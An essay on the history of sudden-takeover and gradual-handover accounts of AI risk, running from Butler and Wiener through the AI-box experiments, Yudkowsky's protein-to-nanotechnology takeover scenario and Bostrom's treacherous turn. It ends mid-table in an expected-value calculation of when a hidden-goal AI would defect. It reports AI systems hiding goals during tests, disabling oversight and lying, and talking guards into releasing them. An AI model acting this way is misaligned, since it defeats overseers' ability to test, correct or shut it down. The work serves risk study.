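# Sudden AI takeover and gradual handover of control: a history of two accounts of AI risk

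## Two accounts of how people could lose control to AI

Researchers and governments use the term "loss of control" for the possibility that people will become unable to direct advanced AI systems or take back decisions they have handed over to them. Writers have described two ways this could happen. In a sudden takeover, AI systems act against their overseers and gain lasting power in a short time. In a gradual handover, people lose control through many separate decisions to let AI do what people did, none of which has to involve a hostile machine. Two invented cases show what each might look like.

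A laboratory builds a system to run scientific research, and its staff test it for a month before release. Training has given the system an aim that nobody intended, which is to keep its computers running whatever the consequences. It can tell a test from real work. During the tests it is helpful and lets engineers switch it off, because they would retrain it if it resisted. The staff approve it. Six months later it has copies on too many machines for anyone to switch them all off, and that week it stops cooperating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this pattern the treacherous turn.

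The other case is duller. An insurance company buys software that recommends which claims to pay, and a clerk approves each one. The clerks almost always agree with the software, so the company drops the approval for small claims and saves some money. A year later it drops the approval for large ones, then hands over pricing, then the investment of its reserves. Its rivals do the same, and any firm that brought the clerks back would have to charge more. After fifteen years nobody on the staff could do the work by hand, and the board signs what the system sends it. No program in the building ever disobeyed anyone. (Andrew Critch's "production web" is roughly this company multiplied into an economy.)

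Both cases have some basis in evidence. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) write that AI models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests. They also describe experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. For the insurance company, the nearest evidence is on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Bengio and colleagues find that this evidence has also grown. Both bodies of evidence cover only the early steps. The experimenters gave the models the goal and the pressure to reach it, so the experiments don't show a system hiding an aim of its own for months. Bengio and colleagues also call it "highly speculative" that many small losses of human judgement could add up to a change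 in a whole society.

### Terms

Definitions of loss of control differ, and some exclude the insurance company. Bengio and colleagues define it as at least one general-purpose AI system running "outside of anyone's control", with people able to regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which defines it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the European definition, the insurance company may never lose control, because its managers can shut the model down at any time if they are willing to close the company too.

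The wording about cost fits that case better, since bringing back the clerks would be ruinously expensive. But Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter to active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. They leave out passive loss of control, in which the harm comes from broad reliance on AI, though they discuss parts of it under human autonomy. A history of both accounts needs a wider definition, in which people can no longer direct AI systems or take back the decisions those systems make, or can do so only at extreme cost. This definition does not require extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the wording of Bengio and colleagues, notes that even a permanent loss of control could vary in severity, and that the complete marginalisation of humanity is one possible result.

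An AI has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operator wants. The researcher Paul Christiano gave the term this deliberately narrow meaning in an interview with Filan (2021). His essay *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* compares such a system to a human assistant who is trying their hardest and may still get things wrong. The laboratory's system lacks intent alignment, but the insurance company's software could have it fully at every stage and the outcome would be the same, because the problem there is what the operators want from month to month.

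Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Speed matters because it affects who has time to react. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* explains Bostrom's reasoning that a takeoff of days or hours would leave existing institutions practically no time to slow the system down or check it.

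An intelligence explosion is one way to get a fast takeoff. In the interviewer's gloss that Fitch, in *Letter from Utopia*, put to Bostrom, intelligent machines design ever more intelligent machines, with growing skill and speed. Bostrom's chapter has a simple equation for it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does most of the work on itself, that effort rises in proportion to its intelligence. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, the two cancel and intelligence grows only linearly. Self-improvement alone therefore does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, which also depends largely on how quickly the easy improvements run out.

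A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a single state, company or AI system to dominate the world. A unipolar world has one dominant actor equipped with AI, and a multipolar world has several.

### Four questions in one contrast

"Sudden" and "gradual" sound like two ends of a single scale. Each word actually packs together answers to four questions:

- How fast does AI ability grow?
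- How abruptly do people lose control?
- Does any AI seek power?
- How many actors are involved?

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sorts six kinds of catastrophe by properties such as intent and the number of agents. Its two categories for loss of control each combine several properties. "Sudden loss of control" covers an AI that rapidly becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than people at nearly everything, and then carries out a catastrophic plan as a single agent. The argument behind this scenario is that such an AI would tend to seek power whatever its original goal, since power helps with almost any goal. "Gradual loss of control" covers harm that nobody intends and that many agents produce together. These definitions fairly reflect how people use the terms, but they leave no obvious place for an AI that improves slowly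 and then seizes power, or for a superintelligence that appears within a week and takes over the economy because people invite it to.

The answers tend to go together for a reason. Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) traces several parts of the sudden account back to one assumption, a discontinuous jump in AI ability. If ability grew in small steps, people would presumably catch weaker systems trying and failing to deceive them, and could learn from those failures. Rival systems would also be close behind the leader, making it hard for any one of them to dominate. A jump would remove both protections, so anyone who expects one has some reason to think an abrupt takeover by a single AI is more likely.

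A sudden jump in AI ability would make a sudden takeover more likely, but far from certain. Slow growth in ability is even weaker evidence that people would lose control gradually. In an invented example, a dozen power companies let AI systems balance the load on an electricity network for twenty years. The systems get a little better each year, and nobody ever observes a jump. All the companies license the same underlying model, whose training has given it a hidden preference for staying in operation. For two decades the engineers could take back control in a day, at a tolerable price. Then, during a storm one winter night, when the engineers have lost their manual skills, the systems lock them out everywhere at once.

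| Question | Sudden takeover, as usually told | Gradual handover, as usually told | The electricity network |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does AI ability grow? | From human level to far beyond it in days or months | Over years or decades | Over twenty years |
| How abruptly do people lose control? | Within hours or weeks | Step by step, with no clear date | In one night |
| Does any AI seek power? | Yes | It need not | Yes |
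| How many actors are involved? | One AI system, as a rule | Many firms, governments and AI systems | A dozen companies, many copies of one model |

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the leading American stock indices fell, erasing almost $1 trillion of market value, and rebounded in less than half an hour. Investigators found that one very large sell order had triggered the crash and that high-frequency trading algorithms had made it worse by selling in turn. Chin offers the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control because the market collapsed in minutes while the move to automated trading had taken years. It is a good example of slow adoption followed by abrupt failure, with many actors and no machine with a goal beyond its next trade. It is a much weaker precedent for losing control, because prices recovered the same afternoon.

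Chin's precedent for sudden loss of control, the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, also only partly fits the sudden account. The coup ended 46 years of democratic rule and began 17 years of dictatorship. The loss of control was abrupt, lasting and hostile, but it didn't require a leap in the armed forces' abilities, because they used means they already had against the government.

Whether a loss of control is abrupt also depends on which moment counts as the loss. Suppose the electricity network had no hidden preference, but failed one night, years after the last engineer who could run it by hand had retired. A newspaper would date the disaster to that night. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control by whether people can regain it, so by their definition the loss happened years earlier, and nobody noticed. Two writers could agree on every event and still disagree about whether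 the loss was sudden or gradual.

### The historical claim

The field's history is often described as a shift from the sudden account to the gradual one. Adamczewski, writing at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in February 2019, gave an early and careful version of a similar view. He wrote that the early arguments, above all Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), focused on alignment and assumed a discontinuous jump, and that arguments without this assumption had only recently become prominent. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) still described the conventional discussion as focused on abrupt, dire events, and contrasted it with a hypothesis in which smaller disruptions build up over time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, writes that a "new class" of gradual scenarios has recently emerged as an alternative to conventional accounts of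 rapid takeover.

These statements are somewhat hard to reconcile, because the change was described as recent in 2019 and again in 2026. Jedlička's examples of the conventional account also start in 2008 and include some from 2025 and 2026, which makes it hard to believe that another account has replaced it. The three authors may well have different changes in mind. Adamczewski's concerns how fast AI ability grows, while Kasirzadeh and Jedlička focus on how the harm comes about.

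One part of the claim is that writers worked out the sudden account before the gradual one. A series of early texts in which machines turn on their makers and quickly win would support this, if nothing comparable about dependence on machines appeared until much later. A single early text with a clear gradual mechanism would seriously weaken it. There is at least one candidate, Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* discusses in a footnote. The machines in the novel never take control, but Alan Turing cited it when he wrote about losing control to machines. To count, a text has to explain how people would come to lose control and why they could not simply stop, not just express a general unease about machinery.

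The other half, that the gradual account replaced the sudden one, needs stronger evidence than the appearance of new gradual scenarios, since a field can add an account without dropping the old one. The best evidence would be people who once held the sudden account and later gave it up in print. The claim would also be stronger if new versions of the sudden account became rare or came only from marginal figures. Prominent new versions would count against replacement, as would writers who hold both accounts at once.

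Some apparent changes of mind may instead reflect a change in who counted as part of the field. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested that there were surely people in 2010 who worried mainly about bad people misusing AI, and that by 2019 more of them were counted. If so, the average opinion could have shifted a long way without anyone being persuaded. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a more modest reading, in which researchers became less confident in a discontinuous takeoff but kept most of their other assumptions. On that reading, the answer to one of the four questions changed. A researcher could stop believing in the overnight jump and still expect a power-seeking AI to take over, but a few years later and with more warning.

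## Machines people come to depend on: from Butler to Bostrom, 1863–2004

### Butler's bargain

On 13 June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, ran a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman farming sheep in the province. He had got a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. In the letter he applied Darwin's theory to steam engines.

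*Darwin Among the Machines*, Samuel Butler's letter to The Press, treats machinery as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. People keep the machines that serve them well and build better versions, so machines improve much faster than animals do. People also keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. By then, a person would be to a machine as a horse or a dog is to a person. Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, since they would need people to feed and repair them and to build their young. In the letter, people become more subservient "day by day" as more of them spend their working lives tending engines, without any machine rebelling.

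Butler ends by demanding the immediate destruction of every machine. He argues that anyone who calls this impossible has conceded that "the mischief is already done". The argument is a joke, but it contains a serious test of whether people can still go back and how much they would have to sacrifice to do so. Bengio and colleagues use a similar test in their definition of loss of control.

In the letter, Butler says little about why nobody stops earlier, except that people's interest lies in improving machines. He gave a fuller explanation nine years later in his novel *Erewhon*. In the preface to the revised edition, he recalls that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote, and that he rewrote and enlarged it in 1865 for a paper called the *Reasoner*. The novel's narrator visits a country that has banned machinery and translates the treatise that persuaded its people to do so. According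 to the treatise, machines can't compete with one another, so people do the competing for them. A manufacturer who neglects the best machinery falls behind his rivals and may be ruined. Each improvement therefore pays the person who makes it, or at least saves him from a loss, and meanwhile "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". The treatise also claims that if people lost all their machines and mechanical knowledge at once, they would be extinct in six weeks.

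Butler's account meets both conditions for an early text to count as gradual. People lose control through ordinary commercial decisions, and they can't stop because whoever stops first is ruined. Butler did think a whole society could turn back. The Erewhonians destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years, but only after a civil war said to have killed half the population.

It is hard to tell how much of this Butler believed. He published a second article in The Press that took a different view of machines, and it too went into *Erewhon*, where a rival philosopher argues that tools are extra limbs and do not rule the people who use them. Butler never settles the dispute. Still, the mechanism was in print by 1872, which makes it hard to argue that nobody had worked out the gradual account until after the sudden one.

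### Turing's borrowing

Alan Turing had read *Erewhon*, or at least knew what was in it. He gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to resist them for fear of losing their jobs. He thought the machines would probably soon outstrip human ability, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he concluded, people should expect the machines to take control in the way Butler had described.

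Turing's citation of Butler makes their views sound closer than they are. Butler's machines need no great intelligence to become masters, because people's reliance on them is enough. Turing took the ending from Butler, but in his talk the machines take control because they quickly become more intelligent than people. He doesn't explain how this intelligence would put them in charge, or whether people could prevent it. In another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he allowed that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, though he thought humanity would still feel humbled. He therefore hardly counts as an exponent of either account.

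### Wiener, Samuel and the time to intervene

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago on where automation was heading, and *Science* published the text the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener names Butler four times but doesn't mention Turing's talk. He complains that people had "pooh-poohed" the dangers because they assumed a machine could produce nothing its makers had not put into it. He adds that machines, which had only power in Butler's day, now also had some capacity for thought and communication, and that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer.

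Wiener's own argument is mainly about time. A machine can escape its operators' control without being cleverer than they are. If it works much faster than they do, they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. He compares this to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake. An off switch is therefore not enough, because the operator must also know when to use it. Wiener also compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but he falls over because they send back no information about where his limbs are.

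Two of Wiener's examples show what could go wrong. In one, a military machine learns to fight from war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to train it. If the scoring rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. The other is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is long enough to notice unsold bottles, so the example illustrates an owner's inattention better than a machine's speed. In both examples the machine does exactly what its instructions require, which is why Wiener insists that people be "quite sure" they have given it the purpose they really desire.

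Wiener also saw the opposite problem, in which processes such as political history or the growth of science move too slowly for any individual to judge. Fifty years of science are like a day in one person's life, so a scientist sees only a small part of what he is contributing to. Wiener therefore warned against assuming that using new powers faster is always better. His article treats both problems, machines that act before anyone can react and developments too long for anyone to take in, as mismatches between human and other time scales.

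Wiener thought that people often could not reverse a loss of control within a single operation, because machine action could be "so fast and irrevocable" that they lacked the information to intervene. He was less fatalistic about society as a whole, provided people kept up the effort of understanding. In 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand. He replied that there was definitely a danger and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". In a passage that The Marginalian (2019) quotes from *God & Golem, Inc.*, his book from the same year, he wrote that the future would demand more and more of human intelligence and would be no "comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. This is closer to Butler than the bottle factory example is, because the failure lies with people who would rather not do the work.

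One of Wiener's examples was a checkers program developed at IBM that, after ten to twenty hours of learning, could beat the man who had programmed it, Arthur Samuel. Wiener wrote that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. Samuel published a reply in *Science* that September, labelled a refutation. *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, from Today in Science History, preserves a passage in which he writes that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer laid down. He adds that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of the machine that has not been put in, which is almost word for word the belief Wiener had set out to attack.

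Samuel and Wiener could agree on every fact about the checkers program and still disagree about what control required. Samuel had written the rules by which the program adjusted its play, but he could not have predicted the adjustments. He thought a programmer exercises control by giving instructions beforehand. Wiener thought control also required someone to understand the machine while it was running and to step in. Samuel's point about will is a good answer to the fear that a computer will develop ambitions of its own, but it does not address the danger to the owner of the bottle factory, whose machine has no will and follows its instructions to the end.

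Samuel kept to his view, and in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later he returned to the dispute in comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. That paper, written in the early 1950s, argued that the danger of machines came from human stupidity and that machines had no will of their own. Samuel (1981) found it level-headed, and contrasted it with the "almost paranoid obsession" of the 1960 article. He thought Wiener had been calm earlier because he believed computers would always be severely limited. Those limits were disappearing, but Samuel thought the conclusion about will was still sound. He listed speed among the computer's advantages, estimating it at a million times the brain's, but did not consider how that speed affects an operator's chance of intervening.

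Samuel added that by 1981 events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. This is reasonable as a report on the previous two decades but weaker as a refutation, because Wiener had tied the danger to machines becoming more capable, and Samuel himself was describing how quickly that was happening.

### Drifting into dependence

The political theorist Langdon Winner took up the fear of runaway machinery in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). The book deals with technical systems in general, such as power grids and transport networks, and the organisations that run them. Its central mechanism is "reverse adaptation", in which people change their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, an agency built for one mission looks for another when the first is complete, and an industry gains influence over its regulators. This can happen without anyone intending the overall result,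 and without the machines having any aims.

Winner thought people could still reverse much of this. To find out how much, he proposed that they temporarily disconnect or take apart selected systems and observe what they could no longer do. He called this "epistemological Luddism", after the English workers who broke textile machines. His remedy was far milder than the Erewhonians', and unlike them, he assumed that nobody yet knew which systems people depended on.

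The best-known statement of the drift into dependence on machines comes from the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which *The Washington Post* printed in 1995. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reproduced the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in April 2000. It had troubled him since 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted the passage and named its author only on the following page. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy condemned him but admitted that he saw some merit in his reasoning.

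Kaczynski begins by supposing that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. People then either let the machines make decisions without supervision or keep control. In the first case, he argues, people would accept more of the machines' decisions as society grew more complicated, because those decisions brought better results. He offers this as an answer to the objection that nobody would be foolish enough to hand over all power, since nobody would have to, and the machines would not have to seize it either. Eventually people would no longer understand the decisions needed to keep society running, and "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people did keep control, he expects that it would belong to a small elite that no longer needed everyone else's labour. Even a kind elite, he thinks, would reduce the masses to domestic animals.

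In this passage Kaczynski considers an outright seizure of power and sets it aside in favour of drift. He thought the drift could not be reversed once it was complete, and he wanted a revolution against industrial society before then. Joy rejected the violence and called for researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work, which also meant acting early. The domestic animals in the passage recall Butler's horses and dogs, but the comparison is too obvious to show that Kaczynski borrowed it. A better-documented link is the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, since Winner and Kaczynski had both read his work on technology as a self-expanding system.

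### Bostrom's bangs and whimpers

Two years after Joy's essay, Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) included both a sudden and a gradual danger in one classification of the ways humanity could go extinct or permanently lose its potential. "Bangs" are relatively sudden disasters that wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth. Bostrom lists a badly programmed superintelligence among them, giving the example of a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the matter of the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. Much as in Wiener's war game, the machine is dangerous because its makers gave it the wrong goal, and nobody survives to correct the mistake.

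"Whimpers" are slower. In a whimper, a civilisation far more advanced than ours survives but gradually evolves until almost nothing people value is left in it. This happens through competition, because beings that devote themselves entirely to reproducing or seizing resources come to outnumber those that spend part of their time on anything else. Bostrom thought this might take a long time, but that choices made fairly soon could determine whether it became unavoidable. A 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment later cited the category. The two ideas are related, but a whimper concerns what survives competition among very advanced beings, and it can happen even if people never delegated a decision to a machine.

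The connection is closer in Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines people who have copied their minds onto computers and can buy ready-made modules for particular mental tasks. A standard arithmetic module might outperform the part of a person's mind that does arithmetic, so the person replaces that part, and then others. Competition rewards each replacement. The result may be a busy and highly productive economy in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, consciousness survives, but competition eliminates play, humour and other activities that no longer help anyone get ahead. Butler's manufacturer faced the same kind of pressure from his rivals, though he stood to lose his independence rather than his mind.

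Bostrom did not think individuals could stop this by making better choices, because others would outcompete whoever held back. Under some conditions, he argued, the only remedy would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which could tax or restrain the ruthless competitors. It might be a world government or a superintelligent machine, and it would have to exist before those competitors became too strong. Bostrom had thus described both dangers ten years before *Superintelligence* appeared. His remedy for the slow one would concentrate power in a way that made a mistake like the mathematician's machine impossible to undo.

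## Sealed computers and the treacherous turn, 2002–2014

One precaution against a machine like the mathematician's is to keep it on an isolated computer, where it can only exchange text with its programmers. Writers on AI call this boxing. The programmers would question the AI, study its answers, and release it only once they believed it was safe. Boxing appeals to people who doubt that anyone can specify a machine's purpose correctly the first time, because programmers could find a mistake before it did harm outside the computer.

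By 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had often heard the proposal to seal an AI inside a computer. He usually replied that people are not secure systems. His mailing-list message *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) presents the dispute as a dialogue. One speaker wants to seal the AI in hardware with a single channel to the original programmers. The other answers that this might hold an AI less intelligent than a person, but that one which thinks faster and better than people would talk somebody into releasing it. Stronger computer security would not help, because the AI would be persuading the person able to release it.

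The first speaker replies that he can always say no, and that he can't imagine any words that would change his mind. Yudkowsky thought this was weak evidence, because someone who can't think of a persuasive argument has only failed to find one so far. He offered to settle the matter with a game.

### The AI-box experiments

Yudkowsky played the AI, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who alone could let it out. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. Nathan Russell let the AI out in March 2002, though he would have received $10 for keeping it in. David McFadzean also let it out that July, when he would have received $20 for keeping it in.

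Yudkowsky wrote a full protocol only after the second game, though he says he had followed the AI player's rules in both games. The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper real money or make real threats, and can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong phrase. The gatekeeper must voluntarily decide to release the AI. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including flat refusal, but must keep talking until the time is up.

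Some of these rules make the game harder for the AI than a real escape would be. A real AI might get out by persuading the gatekeeper to build something from a complicated blueprint, but a player who did this would not have won. Boxing has this weakness even with an incorruptible guard, because people build an AI to use its output, and any output they use has left the box. Other rules favour the AI. There is only one gatekeeper, who can't consult friends, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players just pretend that a week has passed. Yudkowsky suggested that later players try a committee of gatekeepers, but said he didn't have time to run such games himself.

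Yudkowsky played three more games against single gatekeepers, which he describes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He thought they were more curious than convinced that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he checked that they could afford to lose it. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

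Nobody has published what the players said. When a member of the mailing list asked for the transcripts, Yudkowsky (2002) refused in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. He expected people who read the winning conversation to decide that it would not have worked on them, a conclusion they would find harder to reach if they didn't know what had happened.

The two games of 2002 are evidence against the claim that a determined person can keep saying no. McFadzean had said beforehand that he could not imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to get him to release it, and an ordinary human then persuaded him in one conversation. A better persuader would presumably also succeed at least some of the time.

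The games provide very little evidence of how often an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent, even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample of people who might guard an AI. They were volunteers, and Yudkowsky played the AI every time. A gatekeeper who released the imaginary AI lost only the stake, so some may have given in to reasons that would not move the guard of a real one. Outsiders can't check this without the transcripts. Yudkowsky's reason for keeping them secret makes some psychological sense, but they are the only material that could answer a serious sceptic.

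The two losses also show that people can hold out for a couple of hours with a lot of money at stake, but a real box would have to hold for much longer. If the AI had a 1 per cent chance each day of persuading its guard to release it, independently of other days, the chance that it would get out within a year would be about 97 per cent. The daily figure is invented, and better procedures might push it close to zero, but five short games can't show whether they would.

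### A takeover in one week

Yudkowsky set out what a hostile AI might do with its freedom in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His takeover scenario begins with the speed of thought. Signals in the brain travel at no more than about 150 metres a second, and Yudkowsky argues that physics would allow a machine that thought like a person but a million times faster. It would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours.

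Yudkowsky argues that an AI that thinks much faster than humans would work on getting faster tools, so that it no longer had to wait for people to carry out physical tasks. In his example, the AI learns to design proteins with chosen functions and emails orders for the matching DNA to commercial laboratories. It then gets someone to mix what arrives, through payment or deception. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which the AI uses to build better ones until it has molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical way to make almost anything by placing individual atoms. He imagines the whole process taking about a week, or some 19,500 years from the AI's point of view.

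After that, events would happen at the AI's pace, and people would have lost before they finished thinking that they should act. Wiener had worried about a driver who sees the wall too late to brake, and Yudkowsky describes the same problem on the scale of a civilisation. The AI would not have to be malicious. It neither hates nor loves people, he writes, "but you are made out of atoms that it can use for something else".

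Yudkowsky hedges this story more than people who retell it usually do. He warns that every added detail makes a story less probable but more convincing, and he presents the route through the laboratories as one he happened to think of. A cleverer planner with thousands of years to think would presumably find a better one. This is a fair point about planning, but it makes the scenario hard to test, because showing that one step would fail rules out only Yudkowsky's version.

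The fastest laboratories he mentions delivered in 72 hours, though, so a week leaves room for two deliveries, and the molecular machine would have to work at the first or second attempt. Extra thinking time would help the AI plan an experiment, but the AI could not know the result in advance unless it could already simulate the chemistry accurately. Wiener's problem of reaction time does not depend on such speed, since a takeover lasting six months might still be too fast for governments that needed a year to agree on a response.

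The scenario also needs a reason for the AI to do harm. Yudkowsky criticises people who assume that a machine will do something because it could, and calls this the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but nobody should expect it to unless it has some reason to. He applies this criticism to pessimists as well as optimists.

He finds a possible reason in the way programmers might try to give an AI good aims. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then making that happiness their basic reward. Yudkowsky compares this with a well-known story about the US Army, though he admits the story may be apocryphal. Researchers train a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passes every test on held-back photographs but then fails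 at the Pentagon. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather rather than tanks.

An AI trained on smiles might fail in the same way. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by helping people. Once it is powerful, it may be able to fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces, which its training did nothing to distinguish from happy people. By then it is also clever enough to stop its programmers from correcting it. Hibbard objected that the tank story doesn't apply to reinforcement learning in general, and described a system in which people's expressions of agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness. The AI in Yudkowsky's example need not deceive anyone. It does what its training rewarded throughout, and its good behaviour stops because it has become more powerful.

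The chapter's strategic conclusion also depends on what Yudkowsky calls the first-mover effect. He supposes that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability could either wipe out humanity or, if it were well disposed, prevent a hostile AI from doing so. The lead could be tiny. In one of his cases, an AI masters protein folding three days before its nearest rival, reaches nanotechnology six hours before it, and uses those six hours to disable the rival. If he is right, the outcome depends on whether the first project to pass the threshold gave its AI the right aims, and it matters little whether most other projects are careful.

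In 2008 Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden account, thought sharp jumps in AI ability were likely, mainly because an AI might improve its own design, but he did not claim he could calculate this. If no jumps came, he wrote, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making the majority of AIs safe. He also described a version of the gradual account, in which many AIs come to dominate the world economically and steer the future towards goals that people would find worthless. He classed it with Bostrom's "whimpers" and related categories, and set it aside because it assumed that AI would reach roughly the level of a human genius and stay there, contrary to his own forecast of rapid progress.

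The chapter gives boxing a minor role at best. Yudkowsky argues that a safety plan shouldn't rely on the programmers' ability to monitor the AI, rewrite it or threaten it with force, since a smarter AI might defeat each of these. "No system is secure that searches for ways to defeat its own security," he writes. He thinks other precautions might be worth having, but that it is indispensable to build an AI that does not want to hurt people.

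### The treacherous turn

Programmers who accept this still need to find out what goals their AI has, and the natural way is to watch what it does. Bostrom criticises that method in *Superintelligence*. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a scenario that starts with ordinary accidents. A driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Engineers respond with more capable systems, which have fewer accidents, and people conclude that smarter AIs are safer. A research group then tests a self-improving AI in a sandbox, a closed environment much like Yudkowsky's box. Its behaviour gets better as its intelligence rises, so the researchers let it out, and it destroys them.

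Nobody in the story is especially foolish. They have years of data, a long record of alarmists who turned out to be wrong, and excellent test results. Large industries and many scientific careers also depend on going ahead, so doubters have little influence.

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, quotes Bostrom's explanation of what is wrong with the test. Behaving nicely in the box is "a convergent instrumental goal for friendly and unfriendly AIs alike". It helps an AI pursue almost any final goal, since an AI that behaves badly will stay in the box. A hostile AI that understands its situation will therefore cooperate until it is strong enough to win without cooperating. This is a bigger problem for boxing than the games of 2002, because Yudkowsky had to persuade his gatekeepers to reverse a decision, whereas Bostrom's researchers open the box by following their own procedure.

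Bostrom warned readers against thinking only of an AI that bides its time in order to survive. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expected the programmers to give its successor similar goals. It might even break down in some instructive way to give the engineers who examined it false confidence in their next design. In another case, the AI begins with no plan to deceive anybody. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and for years the best method it knows is to be useful and charming. Then it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. This resembles Yudkowsky's smiling faces, but Bostrom adds that the AI keeps the idea to itself if it isn't yet strong enough to get its way.

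In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom makes the treacherous turn part of a longer takeover story with four phases. In the first, researchers do most of the work of improving the AI, and it depends on them. In the second, it becomes better at designing AI than they are, and its abilities grow rapidly. In the third, it secretly makes a long-term plan, conceals any goal its makers would object to and, if it is still in a box, tries to persuade or hack its way out. This phase, which includes boxing and the treacherous turn, does most to explain why nobody intervenes. In the fourth, the AI no longer needs secrecy. It might attack people directly, or they might die because it covers their habitat with its own factories and power plants.

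By the end of that phase the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, but it would not necessarily use it to take over the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after the Second World War and did not use them to do so. Bostrom accepts that human groups often hold back in this way because their members disagree with one another, doubt that a bid for power will succeed, and have a lot to lose, and because some have moral objections. He argues that an AI might lack most of these restraints, and so would be more likely than a government to use its advantage to form a singleton, the single world power that he had once recommended as a remedy for ruthless competition. The argument rests on an assumption about the AI's goals rather than its intelligence, namely that it values total success far above a comfortable share.

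### Why a good record proves so little

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the treacherous turn works. Suppose a developer builds three generations of an AI system, each more capable than the last, and all three have the same hidden goal. Judged by that goal, continued cooperation is worth 0.3, a successful takeover is worth 1, and a failed attempt is worth 0, because the developer would catch the system and retrain it. The expected value of turning on the developer therefore equals the chance of success, so the system turns when that chance is greater than 0.3.

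| Generation | Chance of success | Expected value of turning | Value of cooperating | What the developer sees |
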